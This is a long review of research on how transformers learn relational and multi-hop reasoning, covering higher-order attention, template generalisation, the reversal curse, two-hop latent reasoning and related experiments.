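Relational attention, described in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2024), needs less compute but still compares only two positions at a time. In ordinary attention, position i receives the content of position j, whereas in relational attention it receives a list of comparisons between the two positions, together with a symbol that identifies j without describing it fully. The model has heads of both kinds. Relational attention therefore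 changes what information passes between positions but doesn't increase the number of entities compared at once, and its compute still grows quadratically with sequence length.

Altabaa and Lafferty found that these models needed fewer examples than ordinary transformers to learn visual puzzles about sameness and difference. The advantage was largest on the puzzle that requires comparing one relation with another. Their language models, trained on 10 billion tokens, also needed less data and fewer parameters to reach a given level of performance. The largest model they released has 1.3 billion parameters. Better prediction of ordinary text is only indirect evidence that a model has learned relational rules, since many other things could improve it.

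### Tests on language models, and cheaper versions

The largest of these experiments with three-way attention in language comes from Meta. Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Simplex*, used 2-simplicial attention, which is third-order attention under another name. The score for positions i, j and k multiplies three lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

score(i, j, k) = Σₗ qᵢₗ kⱼₗ k′ₖₗ / √d

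Here q is the query, k and k′ are keys from two separate sets, d is the length of each vector and l indexes its entries. To reduce computation, Roy and colleagues used this attention in every fourth layer and limited it to a window, so that a token can combine one of roughly the last 512 tokens with one of the last 32. This takes about as much computation as ordinary attention over 48,000 tokens. It could link Bob, Joe and Sue in neighbouring sentences, but not across chapters.

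The experiments compared pairs of models, one with the new attention and one without, trained on the same number of tokens. The models had 1, 2 and 3.5 billion active parameters (those used for any one token), and up to 176 billion in total. They were tested on four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and coding, where a lower error means the model gave more probability to the correct answers. The new attention brought no gain at 1 billion active parameters, but at 3.5 billion it lowered the error by between 0.45 and 2.27 percent.

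Roy and colleagues concluded that the advantage grows with scale, but they tested only three model sizes. Between the 2-billion and 3.5-billion models, the advantage grew on two of the four tests and shrank on the other two. They described their software as "far away from being used in production".

They also overstate the theoretical case for the new attention by crediting Sanford and colleagues with showing that ordinary attention needs exponentially many layers for triple-matching. Sanford and colleagues proved a limit for one layer, and the number of layers in their multi-layer solution grows only with N².

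Strassen attention, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues introduced, reduces the cost without a window. Its score is a sum of three ordinary comparisons, one for each pair among i, j and k:

score(i, j, k) = (fᵢ·gⱼ + gⱼ·hₖ + hₖ·fᵢ) / √d

where f, g and h are lists that the model computes at each position. Attention turns scores into weights with the exponential function, and the exponential of a sum is a product. Each weight is therefore a product of entries from three tables of pairs, and a computer can add up all the combinations by multiplying matrices. With the fastest known method this takes about n^2.372 steps instead of n³.

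One such layer can in principle compose functions, compose relations and match triples. It can also handle a harder case in which Bob insulted one member of a family and Sue likes a different member. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a layer of limited size with only ordinary and triangular attention cannot handle this harder case.

In the experiments, only Strassen and third-order attention reached high accuracy on every task, and Strassen attention trained faster. The experiments were tiny, with at most eight people in the relation tasks and 35 numbers in triple-matching. Every model had a single layer, so the results do not show whether Strassen attention would do better than adding a few more layers of ordinary attention.

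Work in 2026 has further reduced the computation required. Das, Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention*, approximate part of the calculation so that computation grows quadratically with sequence length, and a token can combine any two earlier ones. After training on 15 billion tokens, their model had a prediction loss of 2.32, against 2.35 for a comparison model. Amiraslani and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Attention*, combine ordinary attention with three-way attention inside local windows. On triple-matching, parity and protein tasks, the combination did as well as or better than either kind alone. *Enhancing Attention with Higher-Order Attention* (2026) proposes weighting neighbouring pairs of keys, much like the version of triple-matching with adjacent partners.

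Attention to triples still cannot follow longer chains in a single layer. *Poly-attention* (2026) describes a family of mechanisms, one of which composes two functions with a single head in quadratic time. It also proves that this mechanism, Strassen attention and third-order attention all cannot compose three functions in one layer when the numbers have limited precision. To find "the birthplace of Ann's husband's mother", a model using any of these would need a further mechanism, another layer or a written intermediate step.

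## Does next-token training find relational rules?

A transformer with a few layers can represent the revenge rule, at least for a few characters, but gradient descent has to find the right parameters. It is hard to check whether it does using web text, because nobody knows how often the text states a given rule or its exceptions. Most researchers instead generate artificial text from a rule they have chosen, train a small model on it and test the model with new names.

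### New names in a familiar sentence

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, turned this kind of test into a mathematical problem. A template is a string with blanks, and each training example fills the blanks with different symbols. As templates, the revenge rule might look like this:

α insulted β. γ likes β. → revenge

α insulted β. γ likes δ. → no revenge

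Many of the templates in the study were simpler, such as αα and αβ, where the model had to classify two symbols as the same or different. The test symbols never occurred in training, so memorising the training examples would not help.

A fully connected network, an older design without attention, fails this test no matter how much data it is trained on. It has separate weights for "C in first place" and "C in second place", and nothing in its design marks these as the same symbol. Attention multiplies the content of one position by the content of another, so it can detect a match whatever the symbol is.

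Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn any finite set of templates, provided that no string fits two of them. On a string of unseen symbols, its error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

except with a probability of about δ. Here n is the number of training examples and C is a constant that depends on the templates. The variety of the examples is ρ: if no name appears in more than one in fifty examples of any template, ρ is at least 50. Both terms have to shrink, so a million stories about the same dozen people would not guarantee success.

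The theorem applies to a single, extremely wide layer in which training adjusts only the final output weights. The experiments trained all the parameters of small transformers with two or four layers. These models also did better on unseen symbols as the number of examples grew, although even a task with two templates needed surprisingly many. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of distance between sentences. Reordering the sentences or putting others between them creates a new template, and the theorem leaves open how quickly C grows as the number of templates increases.

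The theorem also assumes that the answer is a number. In next-token prediction the answer may be a symbol, as when "Bob" should follow "Sue took revenge on", which is harder. For a single attention layer with long embeddings, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that early training does not reduce the error on even the simplest such task, repeating a symbol that was absent from training. Training strengthens the link from each familiar symbol to itself, but a new symbol's embedding has almost nothing in common with the familiar ones. This probably matters less for web text, where an unfamiliar name usually consists of tokens that appeared many times in training.

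Adding two parameters to each attention head largely solves both problems. Attention normally scores positions i and j with xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are their contents and W is a learned weight matrix. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced W with W + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is a learned number. This adds a(xᵢ·xⱼ) to the score, which gives the model a direct signal that the two positions hold the same symbol. A second learned number, b, lets the head pass on a symbol unchanged.

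The change reduced the data needed for template tasks by about a factor of ten. It also helped a little on real text. Adding 288 parameters to a GPT-2 model with 117 million lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.83 to 16.40 on a large collection of Wikipedia articles, though that gain may not come from relational rules. Ordinary pretraining may also produce something similar without the change. Some heads of the standard pretrained GPT-2 already contain a strong diagonal that resembles aI, and the pretrained model did better on a template task than one that started from random parameters.

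### Relations that can be turned around

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, invented small networks of people and described each in a paragraph of simple English sentences, such as "A is the father of B". Some relations were symmetric, such as friend, and others came in inverse pairs, such as father and son. The training text stated both directions of each relation for most networks, but only one direction for another 500. They then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch and gave them prompts about new people, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", where the right continuation is A.

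With 2,000 two-way networks in the training text, a 12-layer model got almost none of these prompts right. With 10,000 networks, it got 95 percent of the inverse relations and 97 percent of the symmetric ones right. Models with two or three layers reached about 85 percent, and a one-layer model reached about 10 percent.

Variety of wording mattered as well. These models were trained on ten paragraphs per network, with different combinations of phrasings. When they were trained on only one paragraph per network, which also meant a tenth of the text, accuracy with 10,000 networks fell to 13.5 percent for inverse relations and 18.7 percent for symmetric ones.

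The test is too easy to establish that this abrupt improvement reflects the discovery of a rule. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching may solve some of the prompts. In the example above, the model can answer without knowing what "father" means, because the prompt contains two names and the answer is the one that does not come just before the blank. The same shortcut works for the prompts about friends. The improvement could therefore reflect the model learning to copy the other name. A better test would include prompts in which copying that name gives the wrong answer.

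Zhu and colleagues also tested a rule about three people: if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. Accuracy on new names stayed near zero with 50,000 networks and rose to 47.6 percent with 100,000, which they interpret as another sudden transition. But if the prompt stated the two facts and ended "A is the grandfather of", a model that picked B or C at random would score about 50 percent, so the result is weak evidence that the model had learned the rule. Most of the study's results also come from a single training run.

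The same models also had to answer questions about people in the 500 one-way networks, such as who the son of A is when the text had stated only that A is the father of B. Accuracy on these questions fell with more data. It was above 95 percent at best with 2,000 networks, as long as the question kept the names in their original order, but below 5 percent with 200,000. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to limited capacity, because the model had many more names to memorise, and deeper models did recover much of the loss. A model can thus get better at using a relation stated in its prompt while getting worse at using one it has to remember.

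### Matching one group to another

Some rules concern whole patterns of relations. Suppose that two companies have the same organisation chart and that Ann's counterpart at the other company is Beth. If Carl is Ann's deputy and Dan is Beth's deputy, then Dan is Carl's counterpart. When nobody has the same relation to two people, this gives a rule about four entities:

R(x, y) & R(x′, y′) & Counterpart(x, x′) ⇒ Counterpart(y, y′)

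In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on facts about relations between entities. The standard version had two groups of ten entities, and each entity had a counterpart in the other group. Every ordered pair in one group received a random relation, and the corresponding pair in the other group received the same one. The training text contained these relations, most of their two-step combinations and nine of the ten pairs of counterparts. The models were tested on naming the missing counterpart in the tenth pair.

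The models first memorised the training facts, then learned to combine two relations they had not seen together, and finally found the missing counterparts. This last step took much longer with more entities, and failed when the training text left out too many of the relations, although the models could still combine relations in two steps.

The effect of the number of relations was less predictable. The models learned to find counterparts when there were 10,000 relations to draw from, but never did with 100. With 1,000, they learned to do it and then lost the ability as training went on.

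A possible explanation is that a relation can act as a label when only one pair has it. A group of ten has 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 relations, almost every pair has its own, which connects it to the matching pair in the other group. With 100 relations, many pairs share one, so the label is ambiguous. Ordinary language is closer to the failed 100-relation version because "likes" and "insulted" hold between millions of pairs, and most possible relations between people go unstated.

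Minegishi and colleagues also looked at how the models found counterparts. During training, the embeddings of the two groups moved into matching arrangements, so that a single shift led from any entity to its counterpart:

embedding of counterpart ≈ embedding of entity + f

Here f is the embedding of a special token used to request the counterpart. In the runs that lost the ability, the two arrangements became misaligned again, which Minegishi and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The model had therefore learned a geometric shortcut for these 20 entities rather than a procedure it could apply to a new company.

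Increasing model size did not reliably help. Models of width 64 almost never succeeded, models of width 128 and 256 often did, and width 512 made learning harder again. Deeper models did poorly until the researchers adjusted the learning rate. These comparisons rest on little data, because holding out one pair in ten leaves a single test question per run, and each result averages three runs.

Pretrained models show signs of a similar process. Minegishi and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompts describing two small matching groups. The internal states of counterparts in the two groups moved closer together in the later layers as the correct answer became more probable. This is a correlation, and the researchers note that stronger causal tests are needed.

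### Rules that need many facts at once

So far the models have needed only a few facts at a time. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* why training can fail when a task requires many facts at once, even if a transformer could represent the solution. They used diagrams of points and arrows, but their main example can also be described as a seating plan.

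Suppose that 2n guests sit either at one round table or at two tables of n. The text lists, in random order, who sits to the left of whom, and the model must predict whether Ann and Bob share a table. If there is only one table, they sit opposite each other. The only way to find out is to follow the statements from Ann, neighbour by neighbour, until they lead to Bob or back to Ann, which takes n steps. Any n − 1 of the statements are equally likely under both arrangements, so they provide no information about the answer.

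The globality of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that together give a usable amount of information about the answer, for a reader who also knows how often each token occurs. More exactly, it is the size of the smallest set S of positions for which

I(X_S, P; Y) ≥ 1/Lᶜ

where X_S is the content of those positions, P is the count of each token, Y is the answer, L is the length of the input and c is some constant. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the seating plan, globality is at least n. For the revenge templates it is at most two, because the name of the person insulted and the name of the person liked decide the answer.

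Gradient descent has the same difficulty with high-globality tasks as with parity. Parity's globality is k, the number of relevant bits, if k is at most half the total number of bits. With 14 guests, a model that combines three of the statements predicts no better than one that combines none, so training does not reward adding a fourth.

In experiments with GPT-2-style models of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed at n = 7 and above, even after 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples. Abbe and colleagues tested an easier version, with 24 arrows drawn at random between 24 points. A transformer reached more than 80 percent accuracy after about 2,000 steps, but further tests suggested that this score was misleading because the model relied on clues such as how many arrows touched the two points in question.

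Abbe and colleagues proved that this barrier exists for a related task with one or three tables. Under certain technical assumptions, a transformer of any polynomial size that starts from random parameters does not learn to do noticeably better than guessing. They conjecture more generally that a transformer can efficiently begin to learn a task only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. Neither the proof nor the conjecture covers a model that has already learned useful steps from other text.

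Globality measures how many tokens a model has to combine, regardless of how far apart they are. If the two decisive facts can be anywhere among 100 sentences, a given pair of positions contains both in about one text out of 5,000. This signal is weak, but it shrinks only with the square of the number of sentences, which is slow enough for the definition to count it as sufficient. The barrier is therefore a bigger obstacle to learning long chains than to connecting two facts, such as the insult in chapter one and the affection in chapter nine, although learning from a weak signal may still require a lot of text.

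### Writing the steps down

A model can overcome the barrier by writing out intermediate steps, an approach known early on as a scratchpad. For the seating plan, it writes Ann's neighbour, then that person's neighbour, and so on. Each new name depends on only a few tokens, so the globality falls to three. Abbe and colleagues' models learned the task easily when the training data included worked examples of this kind. For parity, keeping a running total lowers the globality from k to two.

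Abbe and colleagues extended their theorem to show that a transformer still fails when it can write any text before answering but its training gives no guidance on what to write. The training text has to include useful steps, which ordinary prose often leaves out.

A model that learns to write the steps may also fail when a problem needs more steps than it saw in training. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on plans with 24 guests in which the chain from Ann took six steps, and tested it on chains of 12. It was perfect on the shorter chains but failed on the longer ones because it had learned the number of steps as well as the steps themselves.

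The researchers fixed this with an "inductive scratchpad", in which the model sees only the original question and its latest step when it writes the next one. Every step then looks alike, so the model can repeat the same operation as often as necessary, and it succeeded on the longer chains. With similar methods, models trained on parity with up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55. Models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers, and with a less natural input format, training on up to 4 digits was enough to add 26-digit numbers. In a relational chain, the scratchpad helps by making each hop a separate, identical problem. However, the researchers had to design the scratchpad for each task, and they did not test whether a pretrained model would adopt it by itself.

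### From artificial text to web text

Artificial text makes rules easier to learn. Most of Zhu and colleagues' training paragraphs state both that A is the father of B and that B is the son of A, whereas most writers would leave one of these out. Minegishi and colleagues trained their models only on the last token of each fact, so all the training was about relations. On a web page, most tokens have little to do with any particular rule. Web text has the advantage of size. Zhu and colleagues' models needed about 10 million tokens to pass the threshold, which is very little for pretraining, but those tokens contained almost nothing except the relations to be learned.

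Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model already trained on a large collection of web pages. Before further training, it completed only 6 percent of the inverse relations and 8 percent of the symmetric ones. It was still below 40 percent after training on 30,000 of the artificial networks, but reached about 99 percent at 50,000. Its earlier training on real text did not prepare it for the test, though the invented names may have confused it. Its initial score is also weak evidence about current models, which are far larger.

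Studies of grammar show more directly what models learn from natural text. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 small through 400,000 steps of training on web pages. They cut sentences off after a phrase like "gave the book to the" or "walked to the" and compared the model's predictions for the next word. Verbs of giving take a recipient and verbs of motion take a destination, so the predictions should differ once the model has learned the two classes.

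The two classes separated about 50 steps before verbs of the same class began to differ. For another pair of classes, with verbs such as "speak" and "spray", both changes happened together. In a simple comparison method that counts the words near each verb, individual verbs differed first and clear classes appeared later. GPT-2 therefore did not begin by memorising each verb separately. This is encouraging for relational rules, which also require a model to generalise over words, but learning that one relation predicts another takes more than learning what kind of thing can fill a role.

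Distance mattered here too. The model learned which verbs take an object within the first 100 steps and the verb classes soon after. It learned relative clauses, in which a noun is separated from its verb, as in "the person that they sold the land to", only after about 1,000 steps. It also learned them separately for different kinds of verbs, at a median of 950 steps for verbs like "speak" and 1,900 for verbs of giving. Jian and Manning point out that the general order could reflect how common each construction is as well as how difficult it is.

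*How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) tests a generalisation that comes closer to a relational rule. The researchers taught three models of the BERT family two invented nouns, "thax" for something that people spray or load and "gorx" for the place where it goes. These models fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so they are not next-token predictors. The researchers trained each model on 12 sentences of one type, such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door", and updated only the embeddings of the new words. They then tested whether the model could place the two nouns correctly in 78 other constructions, including "The gorx was sprayed with the thax".

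The models chose correctly in 81.0 to 89.2 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They seem to have done this by treating the new words like familiar ones. The embedding of "thax" ended up near those of words for substances, and that of "gorx" near those of words for countable objects. The models had already learned where such nouns go in sentences with "spray", so they could choose correctly without a general rule connecting active and passive sentences.

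*How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* tested whether models know how active and passive sentences are related, using an invented verb, "blork", with arbitrary preferences about who blorks what. The researchers fine-tuned the models on active sentences with 36 combinations of subject and object. Anyone who understands the passive would know that whatever can follow "I blorked the" can also come before "was blorked", even though no familiar verb has the same preferences. The models learned the preferences and applied them to questions, where the nouns stay in the same order, but did poorly on passives, where the order is reversed. The paper concludes that they relied on word order rather than on who did what to whom. This kind of error would make a model confuse "Bob insulted Joe" with "Bob was insulted by Joe", at least when the verb is new.

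A larger next-token model also had trouble with new combinations. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 3, with 8 billion parameters, to transform sentences, for example by making them passive and then turning them into questions. They trained the model on some pairs of operations and tested it on others. It rarely produced exactly the right sentence unless it had the result of the first operation to work from. But the training set had only about 500 examples of each combination, so the failure may come from too little fine-tuning data rather than from what the model learned in pretraining.

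## Do models infer what separately learned facts jointly imply?

Working out who might hold a grudge against Bob requires out-of-context reasoning if the insult and the fact that Sue likes Joe appear only in separate training documents. Researchers usually test this kind of reasoning with simpler examples, and the simplest test involves only one fact.

### One fact, asked backwards

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short documents about invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. One set of documents always put the description first ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"), and another always put the name first. Each set had 30 facts, each worded 30 ways.

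When training put a fact's description before the name and the question kept that order, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time. When questions reversed the training order, it was right at most 0.1 percent of the time. For facts taught with the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. Smaller models did no better, and neither more data nor extra facts stated in both orders helped. However, GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt.

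Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when asked about the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33 percent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, but Llama models without such training had the same weakness.

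The likely cause is the training objective. A next-token model learns the probability of a text as a product in which each token depends only on the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training on the description-first sentence makes "Uriah Hawthorne" more probable after "*Abyssal Melodies*". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this training does not directly reinforce the opposite prediction, of "*Abyssal Melodies*" after "Uriah Hawthorne". In effect, the model learns to recall the fact from whichever entity comes first.

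Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe one way a model could store facts by subject. Each subject's embedding contains the sum of the answers to all the questions about it, and the rest of the network only picks out the relevant answer. They proved that a one-layer transformer can store R facts about each of N subjects in this way, with embeddings of length 6R log N + 1. Small transformers learned a similar arrangement. When the researchers froze the rest of such a network and gave it suitable embeddings for a new set of facts, it could answer questions about them. In a network like this, learning who composed *Abyssal Melodies* would mainly change the embedding of the composition, not Hawthorne's.

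Models that learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides are better at reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two training methods of this kind and found that they work only if training makes the model predict the entity that a reversed question asks for. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that training on reversed text also helps. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding certain data can teach reversal even to a one-layer transformer.

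The question about Bob raises this problem whether a model starts from Bob or from Sue. It can get to Joe from either name, but it has stored "Sue likes Joe" under Sue and the insult under Bob, so the other fact it needs is stored under the name it didn't start from.

### Two facts, asked at once

Models also have trouble combining two facts when both are stated in the order the question needs. For example, if Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing, then Russ's spouse was born in Showing. The question "Where was Russ's spouse born?" does not mention Hay, the bridge entity that links the two facts.

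Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, generated 693 such trios of a person, a spouse and a city. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on both facts about every trio, putting the two facts in separate documents and wording each one 30 ways. For 450 trios, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. They tested the models on the two-hop questions about the other 243 trios.

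All four models recalled the individual facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps. When they didn't write out the steps, their accuracy was at chance. Llama and Qwen, whose probabilities the researchers could measure, assigned the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another test question.

One possible explanation is that the model looks up the second fact in layers that come too early. The model has to identify Hay in one layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. If it has stored the birthplace in an earlier layer, the forward pass has already gone through that layer by the time the model identifies Hay.

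Balesni and colleagues note that if the storage order were random, about half the facts would be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50 percent. They also tried to force the right order by training only layers 0–12 of Llama on the first facts and only layers 12–24 on the second, but the model still failed. Models given extra training to represent the bridge entity in a middle layer also failed, because they learned to do this only for the training questions. The researchers suspect a mismatch of form. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer and to start from "Hay" as an input, and the two internal representations may not be interchangeable.

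### Where the second hop fails

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the failure in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts and some two-hop combinations of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second hop in some training combination, even if the first fact had never appeared in one. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance, even with longer training.

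The model completed the first hop, identifying the bridge entity by the fifth layer. Late in training, it still gave the right answer when the researchers replaced its representation of the bridge entity with one taken from a different fact about that entity.

The failure arose in the upper layers. When a question involved one fact, the lower layers retrieved the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into an output, using an almost linear transformation. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up a fact themselves, and they had learned to do this only for facts that appeared as second hops in training. An ordinary transformer therefore needs a second copy of each fact in its upper layers, and training creates no pressure to form one unless the text requires it.

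If this is right, a model that uses the same layers twice should do better, because the second hop can use the original copy. Zhang and colleagues' model generalised to every type of two-hop question when its top four layers shared parameters with its bottom four.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a model that reused its layers still failed to combine separately learned facts. Their training text stated 10,000 facts about two separate groups of 500 entities, but included two-hop sentences only about the first group. On two-hop questions about the second group, an ordinary eight-layer transformer and one that looped through four layers twice both scored at most 1.2 percent. Zhang and Chen then built looped models that convert their internal prediction of the bridge entity into that entity's ordinary token embedding before the second pass.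 When they trained these models to predict only the answers, two of the three versions scored almost 100 percent, which supports Balesni and colleagues' suspicion about form. Zhang and Chen note that a looped model can also succeed without the conversion if the text has many more two-hop sentences per fact. Their text had only two or four per fact, which may explain why their result differs from Zhang and colleagues'.

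Language models, however, learn to predict every token, which made the task harder. After "Ann's mother's", the next word is a relation such as "birthplace", so training pushes the model to predict a relation when it needs to identify the mother. One of Zhang and Chen's two successful designs failed completely under next-token training for this reason. The other avoids the conflict by computing the bridge, here Ann's mother, in a separate stream that has no token to predict. Its accuracy peaked at an average of 78 percent and then declined, ending between 14 and 86 percent depending on the run, although the model could still recall both facts.

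### Longer training and more practice

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to compose facts if training continues long after it has memorised its examples, a phenomenon known as grokking. The models could combine facts in new ways if those facts had already appeared in training examples that combined two facts, but not if they had only appeared alone. When the task was to compare two entities, the models succeeded with both kinds of fact.

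Long training may have no advantage over shorter training on two-hop examples that cover all the facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compared a model trained on such examples with one that had grokked, meaning that it generalized long after fitting its training data. Both models recovered the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in their middle layers, and they did equally well on new facts.

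Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested the role of practice using English prose. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and trained GPT-2 models from scratch on their biographies. Models trained only on the biographies recalled 97 percent of individual facts but scored close to zero on two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop text about some of the people, in nine different formats, and fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of those people.

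With the best format, the model answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about the rest of the group. For people who had appeared only in biographies, it answered at most 2 percent with any format, even when it could recall 82 percent of the individual facts about them. The model had become able to combine facts about particular people without learning a general procedure for combining facts.

The wording of the extra text also mattered. Sentences that named the person in the middle gave 2 percent accuracy by themselves. They give the model no practice in working out who that person is. Sentences that left the name out, as in "Ann's friend's birthday", raised accuracy to 54 percent in prose and 71 percent in a format that lists relations as structured triples. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2 percent throughout.

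### What larger models can do

These experiments may underestimate models that have read much of the web. Balesni and colleagues had more success when only the first fact was invented. For instance, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions without writing out any steps. It knew the second fact in only about 65 percent of cases, so it probably did better when it knew both facts. Balesni and colleagues had no firm explanation for the improvement. One possibility, which would fit Karmim and colleagues' results, is that Scala, unlike Hay, had already served as a bridge in the pretraining text.

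When a question combines two real facts, it is hard to tell whether a model composed them or answered from memory. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without knowing the year.

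Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tried to prevent this by joining largely unrelated facts, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always giving the most common answer would be correct less than 5 percent of the time. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent. On three-hop questions, they scored 3.9, 7 and 34 percent respectively, and on four-hop questions every model was at or near chance.

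The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that ended with a count from 1 to 300. The count contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without the count, Gemini's scores fell to 46 and 18 percent. Greenblatt warns that users cannot switch off Gemini's written reasoning. The test marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden and inflated Gemini's scores.

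The steep fall with each hop is expected from Ravfogel and colleagues' theory. They proved that a transformer needs either a very large network or very long embeddings to answer k-hop questions without writing out the steps. In one of their two constructions, the network is wide enough to hold every fact about every subject. In the other, each subject's embedding stores the answer to every possible chain of k relations, which means Rᵏ answers if there are R relations. With 50 relations, that is 2,500 answers per subject for two hops and 125,000 for three.

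Smaller models struggle with two-hop questions even when the prompt contains the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with birth years and reports that all its models answered the one-hop questions almost perfectly. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50 percent on the two-hop questions. Most of that model's advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a related task in Greenblatt's study. When the prompt contained a table for each hop and repeated the problem, the model followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75 percent of the time.

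### Relations that need no chain

Comparison may have been easier for Wang and colleagues' models because neither fact depends on the other. To decide whether Obama or Biden is taller, a model can look up both heights in the same layers and compare them afterwards. Greenblatt's results for sums fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0 percent when asked to add two remembered numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. Naming the element whose atomic number equals such a sum adds a look-up that cannot start until the sum is known, and on this task their scores fell to 7.3 and 36.0 percent.

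Models can also infer one hidden fact from many observations. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". No document said that City 50337 was Paris, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed place. After about 5,000 examples per place, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time. It also chose the correct local food with 57 percent probability when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. This required a further inference from the city to its cuisine.

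In another task, the model saw individual inputs and outputs of 19 unknown functions, such as x + 14. It gave a correct definition with probability 0.43, against 0.03 for a baseline that used the wrong function's name. It also worked backwards from an output to a possible input with probability 0.60, against 0.11. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model avoided the reversal failure here because the functions are simple and it already knew how to invert them. The model was least successful at applying one learned function to the result of another, at 0.23 against 0.08, although its training had included practice in composing other functions.

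Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, tested the logical properties of relations more directly. They added new symbols to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained only the embeddings of those symbols, using yes-or-no questions about whether one symbol was smaller than, equal to or a proper subset of another. They then asked the models about statements that followed from the training data, for instance that a < c if a < b and b < c (transitivity).

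With minimal information, the models mostly repeated whichever answer was common in training. Llama answered 97 to 99 percent of the transitivity questions about "smaller than" correctly, but it had seen only positive examples and also said yes to nearly every false statement. It correctly denied that a symbol is smaller than itself only 9 percent of the time, and when a < b, it correctly denied that b < a only 1 percent of the time. Adding varied and contrasting examples raised Llama's average accuracy over all the tests from 45 to 65 percent.

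With the richer data, Llama's accuracy on "smaller than" rose with the distance between symbols, from 61 percent for symbols two places apart to 90 percent for those nine places apart. If it had followed the chain step by step, accuracy would have fallen with distance. Llama had apparently given each symbol a rough position on a scale, and its new embeddings formed a pattern similar to that of ordinary numbers. The two ends may also have been easier, since nothing is smaller than the first symbol or larger than the last. On transitivity of equality, accuracy stayed close to chance, at 57, 55 and 45 percent for two, three and four steps.

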